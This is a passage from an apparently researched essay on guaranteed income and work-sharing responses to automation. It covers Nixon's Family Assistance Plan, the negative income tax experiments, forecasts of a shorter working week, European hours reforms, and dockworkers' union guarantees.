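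### The votes, 1970 to 1972

The plan had to start in the House Ways and Means Committee, whose chairman, Wilbur Mills, was a Democrat and not an ally of Nixon. Administration witnesses told the committee that the plan would let Congress regain control over money that generous states were spending on its behalf. Mills came to support the plan, and the House passed the bill by 243 votes to 155 on 16 April 1970, according to Voteview.

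Most observers expected the Senate Finance Committee to approve the plan too. Its chairman was Russell Long, a conservative Democrat from Louisiana, and its hearings went badly from the first day. Senator John Williams, a Republican from Delaware, used the administration's charts to show that some families would lose money by earning more, because at certain incomes they would lose Medicaid (health insurance for the poor) or a subsidised home. These "notches" came from other programmes, but the plan did not remove them. After three days the committee stopped the hearings and told the administration to revise the bill.

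The revised version came back in June. Long complained that it would cost $9.1 billion, and also that it gave too little to the working poor. On 8 October the committee rejected the plan by 14 votes to 1, with only Senator Harris in favour. It also rejected, by 9 votes to 4, a compromise that the liberal Democrat Abraham Ribicoff had worked out with the White House. Under the compromise, the government would have tested the plan in a few areas for a year, after which it would have taken effect nationwide unless Congress stopped it. In December Nixon wanted to keep the Senate sitting every day but Christmas to force a vote. Republican leaders talked him out of it, partly because voters might blame the party for the loss of a popular increase in Social Security.

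Nixon tried again in 1971, and Mills made the plan part of H.R. 1, the first bill of the new Congress. According to Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*, Mills had calculated that Democrats would lose votes if they blocked the reform. The floor for a family of four was now $2,400. To answer the charge that the plan discouraged work, the administration split it into one programme for families with someone able to work and another for families without. On 22 June 1971 a motion to strike family assistance from the bill failed by 187 votes to 234, according to Voteview, and the House then passed the whole bill by 288 to 132.

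By then Nixon no longer wanted it. Republicans had lost ground in the 1970 elections, and conservatives were restless. In April 1971 he told his aides to "drop the working poor", and in July he let the Finance Committee know that it need not hurry. Meanwhile California's governor, Ronald Reagan, was winning attention with reforms that cut the welfare rolls and pushed recipients into jobs. In 1972 the Democrats nominated George McGovern for President. He had proposed a "demogrant", a payment to families earning less than $12,000, funded by higher taxes on those earning more. Opponents in his own party had said it could cost $210 billion a year. McGovern dropped the idea, but Nixon still campaigned against it.

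The Senate finally debated H.R. 1 that autumn. On 3 October it voted 52 to 34 to set aside Ribicoff's more generous version of family assistance. Two days later it voted 68 to 5 to pass a bill that only authorised trials of three rival plans. Negotiators from the two chambers could not agree on family welfare, so they dropped it and kept the rest of the bill.

### Why it failed

Steensland's explanation is that Americans divide the poor into those who deserve help and those who ought to be working, and that a guaranteed income ignores this distinction. Nixon's plan blurred the distinction by offering the same payments to mothers on welfare and fathers with jobs, but his speeches reinforced it by contrasting the lazy with the industrious. According to Widerquist's review, this rhetoric helped the plan's opponents win the argument.

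H.R. 1 contained new federal payments for families and for the old, blind and disabled. Congress kept only the payments for the old, blind and disabled, whom nobody expected to work. Long's alternative made a similar distinction. He would have kept welfare for single mothers of very young children and offered everyone else a guaranteed job, with $4 billion of extra spending on day care and job creation. Long, a conservative Southern chairman, was thus willing to spend about as much as Nixon and to have the government find work for anyone who wanted it, as long as able-bodied people were not paid for staying at home.

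The attack from two sides mattered most in the Finance Committee in 1970. Conservatives objected to adding millions of people to the rolls. Welfare activists, led by the National Welfare Rights Organization, objected that the guarantee was far below what many recipients in Northern cities already received. According to Zeckhauser and Schuck's *An Alternative to the Nixon Income Maintenance Plan*, critics at the time focused mostly on the size of the guarantee, the treatment of high-benefit states and cities, and the work rule for mothers of school-age children. Liberals also had little reason to give Nixon a victory that his own party would not give him. The liberal Eugene McCarthy joined the committee's conservatives in voting against the Ribicoff compromise.

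Race shaped the debate over the plan. Burns warned Nixon about the "bitterness of the urban white worker", who believed that his taxes supported Black families on relief. Nixon thought this crucial and told his speechwriters to address the working poor and taxpayers, not the "black unemployed". The plan would have shifted federal money towards white workers, and Shultz thought that this would soothe them. Burns and his allies judged the politics better. By 1971 Nixon had concluded that white workers would see the plan as more welfare for other people, even if they stood to gain from it.

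A related argument is that the plan would have raised Southern wages. The federal floor of $133 a month for a family of four was more than three times what the lowest-paying state gave, so farm hands and domestic servants in the South could have turned down the worst jobs, and employers would have had to pay more. This gives Southern politicians a motive to oppose a plan that would have sent their states most of the new money, but it does not explain the committee vote well. Of the nine senators who defeated the Ribicoff compromise, only Herman Talmadge of Georgia and Harry Byrd of Virginia came from the Deep or Upper South, and Long voted for it.

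Widerquist's review calls the defeat "extremely narrow" and suggests that Nixon could have won in 1970 if he had pressed Congress harder. The recorded votes, 14 to 1 in committee and 52 to 34 on the floor, were not close, but no one knows how the full Senate would have voted in 1970, because the committee never released the bill. Nixon was lobbying hard that autumn, so his loss of interest cannot explain the first defeat. It explains much of the second, because in 1971 he had a bill with a comfortable House majority and chose to let it die.

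Unemployment also rose during these years, from 3.5 percent in 1969 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 5.9 percent in 1971, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages. This raised the plan's cost, and Michelmore lists the flagging economy among the reasons Nixon backed away from it. That is the opposite of what would be expected if joblessness pushed governments towards a guaranteed income, but unemployment was mild, so this is weak evidence about what mass unemployment would do.

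### The income experiments

While Congress debated guaranteed income, the government was testing it on several thousand families in the first large randomised experiments in economics. Researchers enrolled low-income families, assigned some of them to a negative income tax for three years or more, and compared their working hours with those of families who got no such payments. The guarantees ranged from half the poverty line to well above it, and the withdrawal rates were mostly between 30 and 70 percent.

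The researchers chose Gary, Indiana, as a site because its population let them study Black single mothers on welfare and because local officials were receptive, according to *The negative income tax* (1981), an article in a government journal. They chose Denver partly to include Mexican American families.

The economist Burtless compiled the main results in *The Work Response*. The last three columns show how the yearly work hours of people on the payments differed from the comparison group's.

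| Experiment | Families | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | −1.2% | −24.6% | not included |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | −2.8% | −27.9% | no estimate |
| Gary, 1971–74 | 1,780 | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |
| Weighted average | | −7.0% | −17.0% | −17.0% |

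Husbands in the negative income tax experiments worked an average of 119 fewer hours a year, about three weeks of full-time work. Hardly anyone stopped working for good. Widerquist (2024) stresses in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* that people who lost or left a job mostly took longer to find the next one.

Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. Burtless calculated that two-parent families in Seattle and Denver received about $2,700 a year more than comparison families got from ordinary welfare, but that husbands and wives together earned about $1,800 less. Their incomes therefore rose by only $900, so taxpayers spent three dollars for each dollar a poor family gained. This is the strongest economic argument that Congress was right to reject the idea.

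The calculation has two weaknesses. First, families on the payments had a reason to hide earnings, and when researchers checked employers' records in Seattle and Denver, they found almost no fall in wives' earnings. In that case the families were better off than they reported, although the cost to taxpayers was the same. Second, people may have valued the time they gained, for instance with their children, and the calculation gives that time no value.

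The experiments were also short, and a worker who knows that payments will end in three years has good reason to keep a job. In Seattle and Denver, some families received payments for five years, and among them the largest fall in hours worked was 13 percent for husbands, 27 percent for wives and 32 percent for single mothers. But the samples consisted of families near the poverty line, whom a guarantee affects most. Widerquist cites a simulation in which a national programme had about a third of the effect found in Gary.

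Recent work suggests larger reductions in work. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reexamined the original records, including paper files from a Canadian experiment in Manitoba. Earlier analysts of the New Jersey experiment had excluded about half of the families, such as couples who separated or missed too many interviews. With those families included, the estimated drop was about a third for women's hours in New Jersey and Manitoba, and 6 to 10 percent for men's work in Manitoba and Pennsylvania. Older surveys had reported that hours in Manitoba barely changed for husbands or wives.

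The same study found benefits that the American researchers had scarcely tried to measure. Manitoba couples on the payments reported being happier and more satisfied with their marriages. Single parents were at the centre of the welfare debate, and *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) found that those already on welfare worked more under the scheme in Denver and Manitoba, which is what Nixon had promised his plan would achieve. The evidence is therefore stronger against a generous, permanent guarantee than against Nixon's plan, which had a lower floor than any of the experiments and would have replaced a welfare system that already discouraged work.

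The most damaging finding was that couples on the payments in Seattle and Denver split up more often than the comparison couples. The researchers' only explanation was that the money freed wives from depending on their husbands, which many people would not count as harm. Researchers argued over the result for years, and the Manitoba experiment found fewer divorces among couples on the payments. Riddell and Riddell now trace the whole effect to Seattle, where the two groups were not comparable before the payments began, and find no effect in Denver or Manitoba.

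The experiments did not decide the fate of Nixon's plan, since none had a final report in 1970. Congress pressed the New Jersey researchers for early results and then complained that they were premature. The Seattle and Denver findings came out later in the decade, during the debate on President Carter's welfare bill, and newspapers reduced them to less work and more divorce. Most of the researchers thought the good news was that the effect on work was small enough to make the scheme affordable, but few reporters noticed this. Carter's bill also failed, and by 1980 the guaranteed income had left mainstream politics. Small-scale trials of basic income revived the idea in the 2010s.

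### What Congress passed instead

The surviving part of H.R. 1 became Supplemental Security Income, which Congress created in October 1972 to replace the separate state programmes for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. The programme, which still exists, is a guaranteed income with a federally funded national floor. Nixon had proposed a minimum of $65 a month for this group in 1969. When the House passed H.R. 1 two years later, he said in a statement held by the American Presidency Project that the amount for the needy aged would rise to $150 within three years. Congress raised the floor for these people without the controversy that surrounded a guaranteed income for families.

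Long's committee had proposed a "work bonus" for low-paid workers as part of its alternative to Nixon's plan, and Congress enacted a similar idea, the Earned Income Tax Credit, in the Tax Reduction Act of 1975. Parents received 10 cents for every dollar they earned up to $4,000, for a maximum of $400. Above $4,000, the credit shrank as income rose, reaching zero at $8,000. If the credit was more than a family owed in tax, the government paid the difference in cash.

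In that respect the credit was a negative income tax, but its payments rose with earnings, reaching their maximum at $4,000, and a family with no earnings received nothing. Nixon's plan would have paid the full $1,600 to a family of four with no earnings and nothing to a family earning $4,000. Congress passed the credit as part of an emergency tax cut in a year when unemployment averaged 8.5 percent, the highest since the Depression, but people who had been out of work all year could not claim it.

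## Forecasts of a shorter working week

Most people who predicted a four-day week or a four-hour day in the 1960s thought it would come without legislation. American hours had fallen for decades and productivity was rising, so they expected the trend to continue. Supporters of a guaranteed income, by contrast, knew that Congress would have to vote for one.

### From Keynes to the futurists

Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week to share out the work that would remain by about 2030, when he expected income per head in rich countries to have risen as much as eightfold. He thought people would be unhappy with nothing to do. Writers usually quote the figure as his estimate of how much labour production would need, a misreading that The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* corrects. Keynes did not explain who would share out the work.

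Other forecasts of the time went further. The technocrats, an American movement that wanted engineers to run industry, promised a sixteen-hour week and $20,000 a year for every family, about $400,000 in today's money. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz predicted a two-hour working day. The Roots of Progress suggests that some of these forecasters may have been illustrating how much a better-run industry could produce, without a firm view on how long people would work.

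After the war the forecasts became more careful. Daniel Seligman, an editor at *Fortune*, calculated in 1954 that since 1929 American workers had taken about 60 percent of their productivity gains as income and 40 percent as leisure. If productivity rose by 2.5 percent a year and the split stayed the same, hours could fall by about 1 percent a year. That would cut a 40-hour week to 32 hours in a little over 20 years, though Seligman allowed 25. The Angry Bear blog post *May Day* collects his forecast and several others below.

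| Forecaster | Made in | Weekly hours | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 1930 | 15 | about 2030 |
| An unnamed "well known labor economist" | 1949 | 20 | 1990 |
| Daniel Seligman | 1954 | 32 | about 1979 |
| First National City Bank | 1957 | 32 | 1988 |
| Clyde Dankert | 1961 | 30 | 1980 |
| Sebastian de Grazia | 1967 | 31, or as few as 21 | 2000 |

Seligman was right about productivity, which grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1954 to 1979. According to Angry Bear, his formula should have produced a 32-hour week and four weeks' holiday by around 1990, but the shorter week did not follow. The weak point was his 40 percent figure. It came from a period that included the Depression, when employers cut hours because they had no orders, and the 1938 law that limited the working week, but he treated it as a lasting preference.

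Politicians also forecast a shorter working week. Richard Nixon promised a four-day week while running for re-election as vice-president in 1956, and called his promises "simply projections of the gains we have made", according to The Intercept (2023).

By the 1960s, some forecasters thought leisure would be a problem. De Grazia, a political scientist, forecast the range shown in the table for 2000 and thought the week might shrink to 26 or even 16 hours by 2020. According to a 1967 newspaper report reprinted in Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)*, he feared that "forced free time" would bring boredom and violence, and that the people who still did routine jobs would become a politically inferior class. The report mentioned a guaranteed annual wage as one possible solution.

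Time's *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay about life in 2000, went furthest. It quoted an estimate that only 10 percent of the population would be working and that the rest would "have to be paid to be idle". By another estimate, even families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year with government benefits, in 1966 dollars, or roughly ten times as much in today's. The essay treated the payments as a consequence of the machines' output and did not discuss how Congress would come to vote for them. In 1969 Nixon proposed paying $1,600 a year to a family of four, but the Senate did not pass the plan.

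### The Senate's 22-hour week

The most repeated forecast, attributed to a Senate subcommittee in the mid-1960s, is that Americans would work 22 hours a week by 1985 and, in some versions, 14 hours by 2000. No subcommittee report containing this prediction has been found. The 22-hour figure almost certainly comes from Juanita Kreps, an economist at Duke University, who testified in June 1967 before a subcommittee of the Senate Special Committee on Aging.

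Kreps started from a projection that output per head would rise from $3,181 in 1965 to $5,802 in 1985 if working time did not change. She then supposed that Americans would take the entire gain as free time and live at the 1965 standard. The week would shrink to

40 × 3,181 ÷ 5,802 ≈ 22 hours.

By the same calculation, the working year could fall from 49 weeks to 27, or people could keep their hours and retire at 38. Kreps called all this an extreme and told the senators it was "not likely". She thought it more plausible that Americans would continue to take about a third of their gains as leisure. That might give them a 37½-hour week by 1980, an extra week of holiday, and time to retrain 1 percent of the labour force every year.

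Later writers repeated Kreps's numbers without her supposition. Miller (2001) wrote in a law journal article, *Revitalizing the FLSA*, that experts had estimated that by the 1990s the United States would have a 22-hour week, a six-month working year or retirement at 38. His source was a book by the economist Juliet Schor, whose later work refers to predictions of a twenty-hour week or a four-hour day by the 1980s. Kreps's actual expectation for 1980 was also wrong, but only by two or three hours a week.

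She also told the subcommittee that the federal government was already responding to unemployment by letting men leave the labour force early on a minimum income. In her view, it was drifting into a policy of early retirement without having asked whether people wanted their free time at the end of their lives.

### The Automation Commission on hours

Kreps's figures came from a study she wrote with Joseph Spengler for the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. The commission expected Americans to keep taking part of their productivity gains as leisure, and listed longer holidays, sabbaticals and gradual retirement alongside shorter hours. It criticised employers for offering a choice between "an arbitrary pattern of work and no job at all", and wanted more part-time jobs.

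President Johnson had specifically asked the commission to consider how long people should work in a day, a week, a year and a lifetime. After many hours of research and debate, its members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation about hours or overtime pay, so the commission took no position on whether the government should shorten the working week. The members agreed unanimously that publishing their differences would be useless. The same fourteen people had agreed on public jobs and on recommending that Congress study an income floor.

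Johnson had opposed a 35-hour week before he appointed them, arguing in his State of the Union address of January 1964 that it would raise costs, increase inflation and share out existing jobs without creating any. He preferred to make overtime more expensive in industries that used too much of it, but Congress did not pass that either.

### What happened to hours

In the early 1960s the average American worker worked about 2,000 hours a year. By 2023 the average was about 1,800, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Around 1960, West German and French workers worked as many hours as Americans or more, with estimates ranging from about 1,900 to 2,200. By 2023 the average was about 1,500 hours in France and 1,340 in Germany.

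These averages exaggerate the gap because they include part-time workers, who are far more common in Germany than in the United States. Full-time employees in rich countries still work 35 to 42 hours a week, according to *Revisiting Keynes' Predictions About Work and Leisure* by Kaplan, Aitken and colleagues. They worked 47 or 48 hours in 1929, and most of the fall came before 1970. Germans and French people also have much longer holidays than Americans.

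Whether American working hours have fallen since the 1960s depends on who is counted. Leete-Guy and Schor (1992), in *The Great American Time Squeeze*, left out people who could not get as much work as they wanted and found that everyone else worked, on average, 138 hours more in 1989 than in 1969. Most of the increase came from women who worked more weeks in the year. Among all adult men, including those without jobs, hours fell by 139. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst measured free time for the whole population, counting housework as work, and found that it rose by 4 to 8 hours a week for women and 6 to 8 for men between 1965 and 2003, according to WORLD's *Stressful leisure*. Men's average leisure also rises when some men stop working at 55, which is different from the four-day week Seligman had in mind.

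The fall in working time is larger when measured over a lifetime. The Roots of Progress quotes estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that a 20-year-old man could expect to spend 49 percent of his remaining waking time at work in 1881, 33 percent in 1951 and 20 percent in 2011. Part of the leisure Keynes predicted therefore arrived, but as retirement and extra years of school. Governments paid for much of it through pensions and education, though few did so because machines were replacing workers.

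### The electricians, the metalworkers and France

Unions and governments have sometimes cut hours so that more people would have jobs. New York's construction electricians went the furthest. Their union, Local 3 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, already had a six-hour day when its leader, Harry Van Arsdale, called a strike in January 1962. After about a week the contractors agreed to a five-hour basic day, or a 25-hour week. Members also worked a regular sixth hour at overtime rates, so in practice many of them worked the same hours as before for more pay. The union admitted about a thousand extra apprentices, including many more Black and Puerto Rican recruits than it had ever taken.

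The local could do this because it controlled the supply of electricians in a city where builders were busy and could pass on the cost. Few other unions had that power. The Kennedy administration, which wanted the country to keep the 40-hour week, disapproved of the settlement, and no large industry copied it.

In West Germany the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, struck for a 35-hour week in May 1984, when more than two million people were unemployed. The strike lasted about seven weeks and stopped much of the car industry. Georg Leber, a former minister, mediated a settlement that cut the average week to 38½ hours from April 1985 and in return let employers set different hours for different groups of workers. Later agreements reduced the week in steps to 35 hours in October 1995, but a strike in 2003 to extend the 35-hour week to the former East Germany failed. In 2018 the union won individual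 members the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, with a matching cut in pay.

Only France tried to shorten the working week by law for a whole economy. A left-wing government took office in 1997, when unemployment was above 12 percent. Its first law, passed in June 1998, cut the legal week from 39 to 35 hours, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Firms that cut hours by 10 percent early and increased their staff by 6 percent could claim large reductions in payroll taxes. The second law, passed in January 2000, settled the details, let firms count 1,600 hours over the year instead of 35 a week, and dropped the hiring condition.

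France's legal working week is still 35 hours, but conservative governments spent the next decade making it easier to work longer. In 2003 and 2004 they raised the yearly limit on overtime, and in 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy exempted overtime pay from income tax. A 2008 law let companies negotiate their own overtime limits. In 2016 a Socialist government allowed company agreements to reduce the overtime premium to 10 percent. The 35-hour mark is now the point at which overtime begins, and full-time employees usually work several hours more.

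### Did the cuts create jobs?

If the total hours of work in France were fixed, cutting everyone's week from 39 to 35 hours would make room for about 11 percent more workers (39 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.11). But the government also wanted workers to keep their monthly pay, which raises the cost of each hour by the same 11 percent. Employers respond by hiring fewer people, buying machines, or trying to get the old output from the shorter week. France cut payroll taxes to prevent this, so any new jobs could have come from shorter hours, cheaper labour or both.

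The French labour ministry credited the 35-hour week with about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, roughly 2 percent of private employment. Its statisticians mainly compared firms that had switched to 35 hours with firms that had not yet done so. The early firms had volunteered, however, and firms that already expected to grow had less to lose by promising to hire, so the estimate may be too high.

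Other economists looked for comparisons that did not depend on firms' own choices. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared Alsace and Moselle with the rest of France. Because they belonged to Germany until 1918, Alsace and Moselle have two extra public holidays, and employers there could apply the reform less strictly. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown faster in the rest of France, but they found no significant difference. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared workers in firms above the 20-employee threshold with workers in smaller firms, which had two more years to comply. They found no significant effect on total employment, but more people took second jobs or moved to small firms, which suggests that some of them had not wanted the shorter week.

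France had already cut the legal week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours just before the cut were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs than similar people who had worked 36 to 39. Most of the 40-hour workers kept their full pay, so they became more expensive to employ.

Jennifer Hunt compared German industries in which unions shortened the week at different times. For each hour that a union took off the standard week between 1984 and 1994, actual hours fell by nearly an hour and hourly pay rose by 2 to 3 percent, enough to keep weekly earnings about level. Employment did not rise, and Hunt thought it might have fallen. Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini later examined national reforms in five European countries and also found no significant effect on jobs.

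On balance, this evidence suggests that work sharing does not cure unemployment, at least when weekly pay stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the case forecasters had in mind, because none of these countries had machines taking over a large share of all work, and most of the studies measure what happened within a few years. The German and French workers also kept their pay and gained time off, which many people would consider a good result even if nobody else was hired.

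### Why American hours stopped falling

Weekly working hours in the United States have hardly changed since the late 1940s, as Leete-Guy and Schor point out. Economists and campaigners offer four main explanations.

Most economists start with what people want. A raise makes time off easier to afford, but each hour off also costs more in lost pay. Keynes expected the first effect to be much stronger. In an essay quoted by Econlib, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue that he was misled by the English gentlemen around him, who lived on income from property and so lost no wages when they were idle. In the same book, Richard Freeman describes the two effects as fairly evenly matched. Americans also found many new things to buy, from washing machines to flights, and better jobs. By the economist Robert Gordon's classification, 47 percent of American jobs were disagreeable in 1910 and only 3 percent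 in 2009.

This explains a lot, but Germans and French people bought the same washing machines and still took more time off. Surveys are also inconclusive. In a 1989 poll cited by Leete-Guy and Schor, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they would give up pay, 13 percent on average, for more free time. Hardly anyone had said so ten years earlier. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and few employers offer the choice.

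Fixed costs per employee are another reason. An American employer who provides health insurance pays the same premium for someone who works 32 hours as for someone who works 40. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and has fixed costs of $200 a week. A 40-hour week costs the employer $1,400, or $35 an hour. At the same hourly wage, a 32-hour week costs $1,160, or $36.25 an hour. The employer would therefore rather have four people working 40 hours than five working 32, although the difference is only about 4 percent. If the worker keeps the full weekly wage, as most campaigners want, the cost per hour rises by 25 percent, to $43.75, so fixed costs matter less than who pays for the time off.

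Another problem with this explanation is that hours levelled off before health insurance became expensive. In *Longer Overtime Hours*, a report for Congress on whether rising benefit costs had made overtime cheaper than hiring, Levine (2000) found that factory overtime averaged 2.5 hours a week between 1956 and 1963 and rose to 3.4 over the next 29 years.

Supporters of shorter hours tend to blame the decline of the unions. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, and about a tenth do now. History partly supports this explanation, since unions fought for the eight-hour day from the 1860s and a union brought the German week down to 35 hours. Naked Capitalism's *Getting Out of the Rat Race* (2022) also presents supporting research, which compares 17 European countries with the United States between 1983 and 2019. Hours were longer where employers and workers bargained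 firm by firm, where top incomes were further above the rest, and where governments provided less education and other services. But American hours stopped falling when unions were at their strongest. In the 1950s Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union, refused to take up a demand from some of his members for thirty hours' work at forty hours' pay. Unions of that period mostly bargained for wages, pensions and insurance.

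Finally, American law and custom tie pay to hours in ways that favour long weeks. The 1938 act let employers demand any number of hours if they paid time and a half beyond a weekly limit, which fell from 44 to 40 hours in the third year (Rones, Gardner and Ilg 1997). Someone paid by the hour loses a fifth of their income by dropping a day, and gains a good deal by working overtime. Managers and professionals are mostly exempt from the overtime rules, so their employers pay nothing extra for a fiftieth hour. According to Miller, the exemption was meant for a small group close to the owners, but it came to cover a large part of the white-collar workforce. A shorter week is therefore expensive for the hourly worker and for the salaried worker's employer. This may be the best of the four explanations for why people who say they want fewer hours do not get them, though it is weaker at explaining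 why they don't demand a change in the rules.

### The 32-hour week, 2023 to 2026

The shorter week returned to American politics in 2023, when the United Auto Workers demanded 32 hours in their strike against the three Detroit carmakers. They won large raises, but the week stayed at 40 hours. In March 2024 the Senate labour committee held a hearing on a bill from its chairman, Bernie Sanders, that would lower the overtime threshold from 40 to 32 hours over four years and forbid employers to cut pay. According to In These Times' *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?*, the Senate had not taken up the subject since 1955.

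Shawn Fain, the auto workers' president, told the senators that he had found talk of a thirty-hour week in his union's archives from the 1930s, yet "deep in the 21st century, we find these ideas unimaginable" (Fortune, 2024). Schor testified that full-time employees still worked an average of 41.9 hours. Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican, replied that no law stopped a company from adopting a 32-hour week, according to Capital News Service's *Senators hear the case for cutting Americans’ work week to 32 hours* (2024). Another witness, the statistician Liberty Vittert, warned that employers would replace full-time staff with part-timers or close. The committee never voted on the bill.

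Supporters now rely mostly on trials in which companies give staff a four-day week at full pay for about six months. Schor leads the research on many of them. Employees report less burnout and better health, and 13 percent say no amount of money would persuade them to return to five days. Meeropol (2026) reports that only 20 companies, about a tenth of the total, had given up the four-day week after a year. The companies volunteered, and Vittert objected that only firms with meetings and coffee breaks to cut can take part, which she estimates excludes more than 70 percent of the job market.

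The four-day-week trials are good evidence that many office workers could have more time off at little cost, but they are almost no help in judging whether shorter hours would reduce technological unemployment by spreading work among more people. The trials begin with two months of reorganisation so that staff can do five days' work in four, and a firm that manages this has no reason to hire more people.

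AI has given the idea new supporters. In October 2025 Sanders's staff published a report that predicted AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years and listed a 32-hour week among its remedies. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested, in a paper on industrial policy, that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week without loss of pay, to pass the gains from AI on to workers. Jacobin's *It's Well Past Time for a Four-Day Workweek* (2026) argues that only organised labour will make employers do this. The arithmetic of the trials supports that view, because if AI lets five people do their week's work in four days, the employer can either give them all Friday off or dismiss one and keep the other four on five days.

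## Job and income guarantees won by unions

In a few trades, unions won contracts that protected workers' jobs or incomes from automation, and in return they let employers bring in machines. The dockworkers and printers who won the best terms could close a port or stop a newspaper from coming out, so employers were willing to pay them not to resist new machines.

Unions dropped rules that made employers use more people than the new methods needed. In return, employers promised current members their jobs, or pay for hours they no longer worked. People the industry might have hired later got nothing, since they had no vote on the contract.

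Covering only current members also made the promise affordable, because the number of people covered shrank as they left. New York's Transit Authority cut its staff from 42,068 to 34,360 between 1955 and 1960 by not replacing people who left, according to the historian Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York*. That is a fall of about 4 percent a year. At that rate, an employer that guaranteed the jobs of 1,000 people would have about 440 of them left after twenty years.

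The transit workers' union accepted this quietly, but in December 1961 it threatened an immediate strike when the authority scheduled a test of a crewless subway train. It won a two-year contract with no layoffs and a motorman on board during the trial. The authority found the savings disappointing and eventually gave up on the train.

New York's elevator operators brought the city to a standstill with a strike at the end of the Second World War. But passengers could learn to press the buttons themselves, and between 1950 and 1970 the number of operators fell from more than 24,000 to about 11,000. The best their union could get was some severance pay, pensions and retraining.

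### The West Coast docks

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had spent decades building up rules that limited the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and sometimes required gangs to handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, agreed to give up most of these rules. The terms are in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the Pacific Maritime Association signed for the employers.

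Employers could now set the size of loads wherever methods had changed, and they no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The basic gang for general cargo fell to about eight, with four more men for loading by hand or two for unloading by hand. The union could still object to unsafe or exhausting work, and its members kept most of the sorting and moving of cargo on the dock, if the employer wanted it done.

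In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to $1.5 million that they had already set aside:

1.5 + 5 × 5.5 = $29 million.

If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's share of the $5 million.

The two sides agreed that part of the fund would guarantee at least 35 paid hours a week. The guarantee applied only if the new methods, rather than a slump in trade, had reduced the work. If the money ran short, the payments would shrink in proportion. The rest of the fund mainly paid for retirement, including a lump sum of $7,920 for a man who left at 65 after 25 years.

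The agreement covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition". It excluded casual workers, men with a lower class of registration and everyone hired later.

The wage guarantee never paid out, because trade grew and the Vietnam War brought more cargo. By 1966 the fund held $13 million in unclaimed money, and the union voted to pay a $1,200 bonus to each of about 10,000 full-time longshoremen, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The next contract dropped the 35-hour guarantee.

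This was bad timing, because shipping containers were about to remove far more work than the changes of 1960 had. In 1971 West Coast dockworkers began a strike that closed their ports for a total of 134 days, and afterwards they got a new pay guarantee. That guarantee still exists, and the employers now describe it as covering up to 40 hours a week.

After container ships stopped calling at Portland, Oregon, in 2015, the guarantee paid dockworkers in the area more than $1.2 million by the end of September (HeraldNet, *Portland dock work wanes but pay doesn't, thanks to union plan*, 2016). Each port contributes according to the cargo it handles, so Los Angeles and the Puget Sound ports largely funded Portland's payments. The plan therefore insures workers against one port losing its work, but it would be much harder to fund if every port lost work at once.

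Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that the members had accepted the machines partly because they "made the work easier", and that their setback was temporary. This was true for those who stayed. In 1999 a registered workforce of 9,619 handled 239.5 million tons of cargo in 22 million paid hours, or about 11 tons an hour, according to the *PMA Annual Report 1999* of the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. The association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) gives average earnings of $225,848 for fully registered longshore workers paid for at least 2,000 hours a year.

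The union made a similar trade in 2002, when employers wanted to track containers with scanners instead of having clerks type in the details. Bacon, in *The Barbed Wire Straitjacket*, reported that the new system would eventually eliminate about 400 of the coast's 1,200 clerks' jobs. No current clerk would be dismissed, since the contract guaranteed every member 40 hours a week for the rest of their career. Later contracts allowed robotic terminals, and employers relied on those contracts in 2019 when the union tried to stop a Los Angeles terminal operator from bringing in driverless vehicles.

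### Guaranteed annual income on the East Coast

In 1958, Atlantic coast dockworkers refused to handle containers packed by other people away from the piers. Two years later, arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay the dockworkers between 35 cents and $1 for every ton of containerised cargo. Employers still pay these container royalties.

The larger bargain, over the size of work gangs, took two strikes to reach. In 1964 a neutral board appointed by the Secretary of Labor recommended smaller gangs in exchange for a guaranteed annual wage. The contract that New York longshoremen accepted in January 1965 cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 by October 1967 and guaranteed eligible workers 1,600 hours of pay a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). After another strike, the New York guarantee rose in 1969 to 2,080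 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours.

The plan topped up what a worker already had:

payment = guaranteed hours × hourly wage − earnings, holiday and vacation pay, and unemployment benefit.

A New York dockworker who earned 1,200 hours' pay and had no other income would therefore receive another 880 hours' pay. This is the negative income tax formula with a withdrawal rate of 100 percent. Someone who expected to work less than a full year gained nothing from working an extra day, so to get people to work, the plan deducted eight hours from the guarantee for each day a dockworker failed to report or refused a job.

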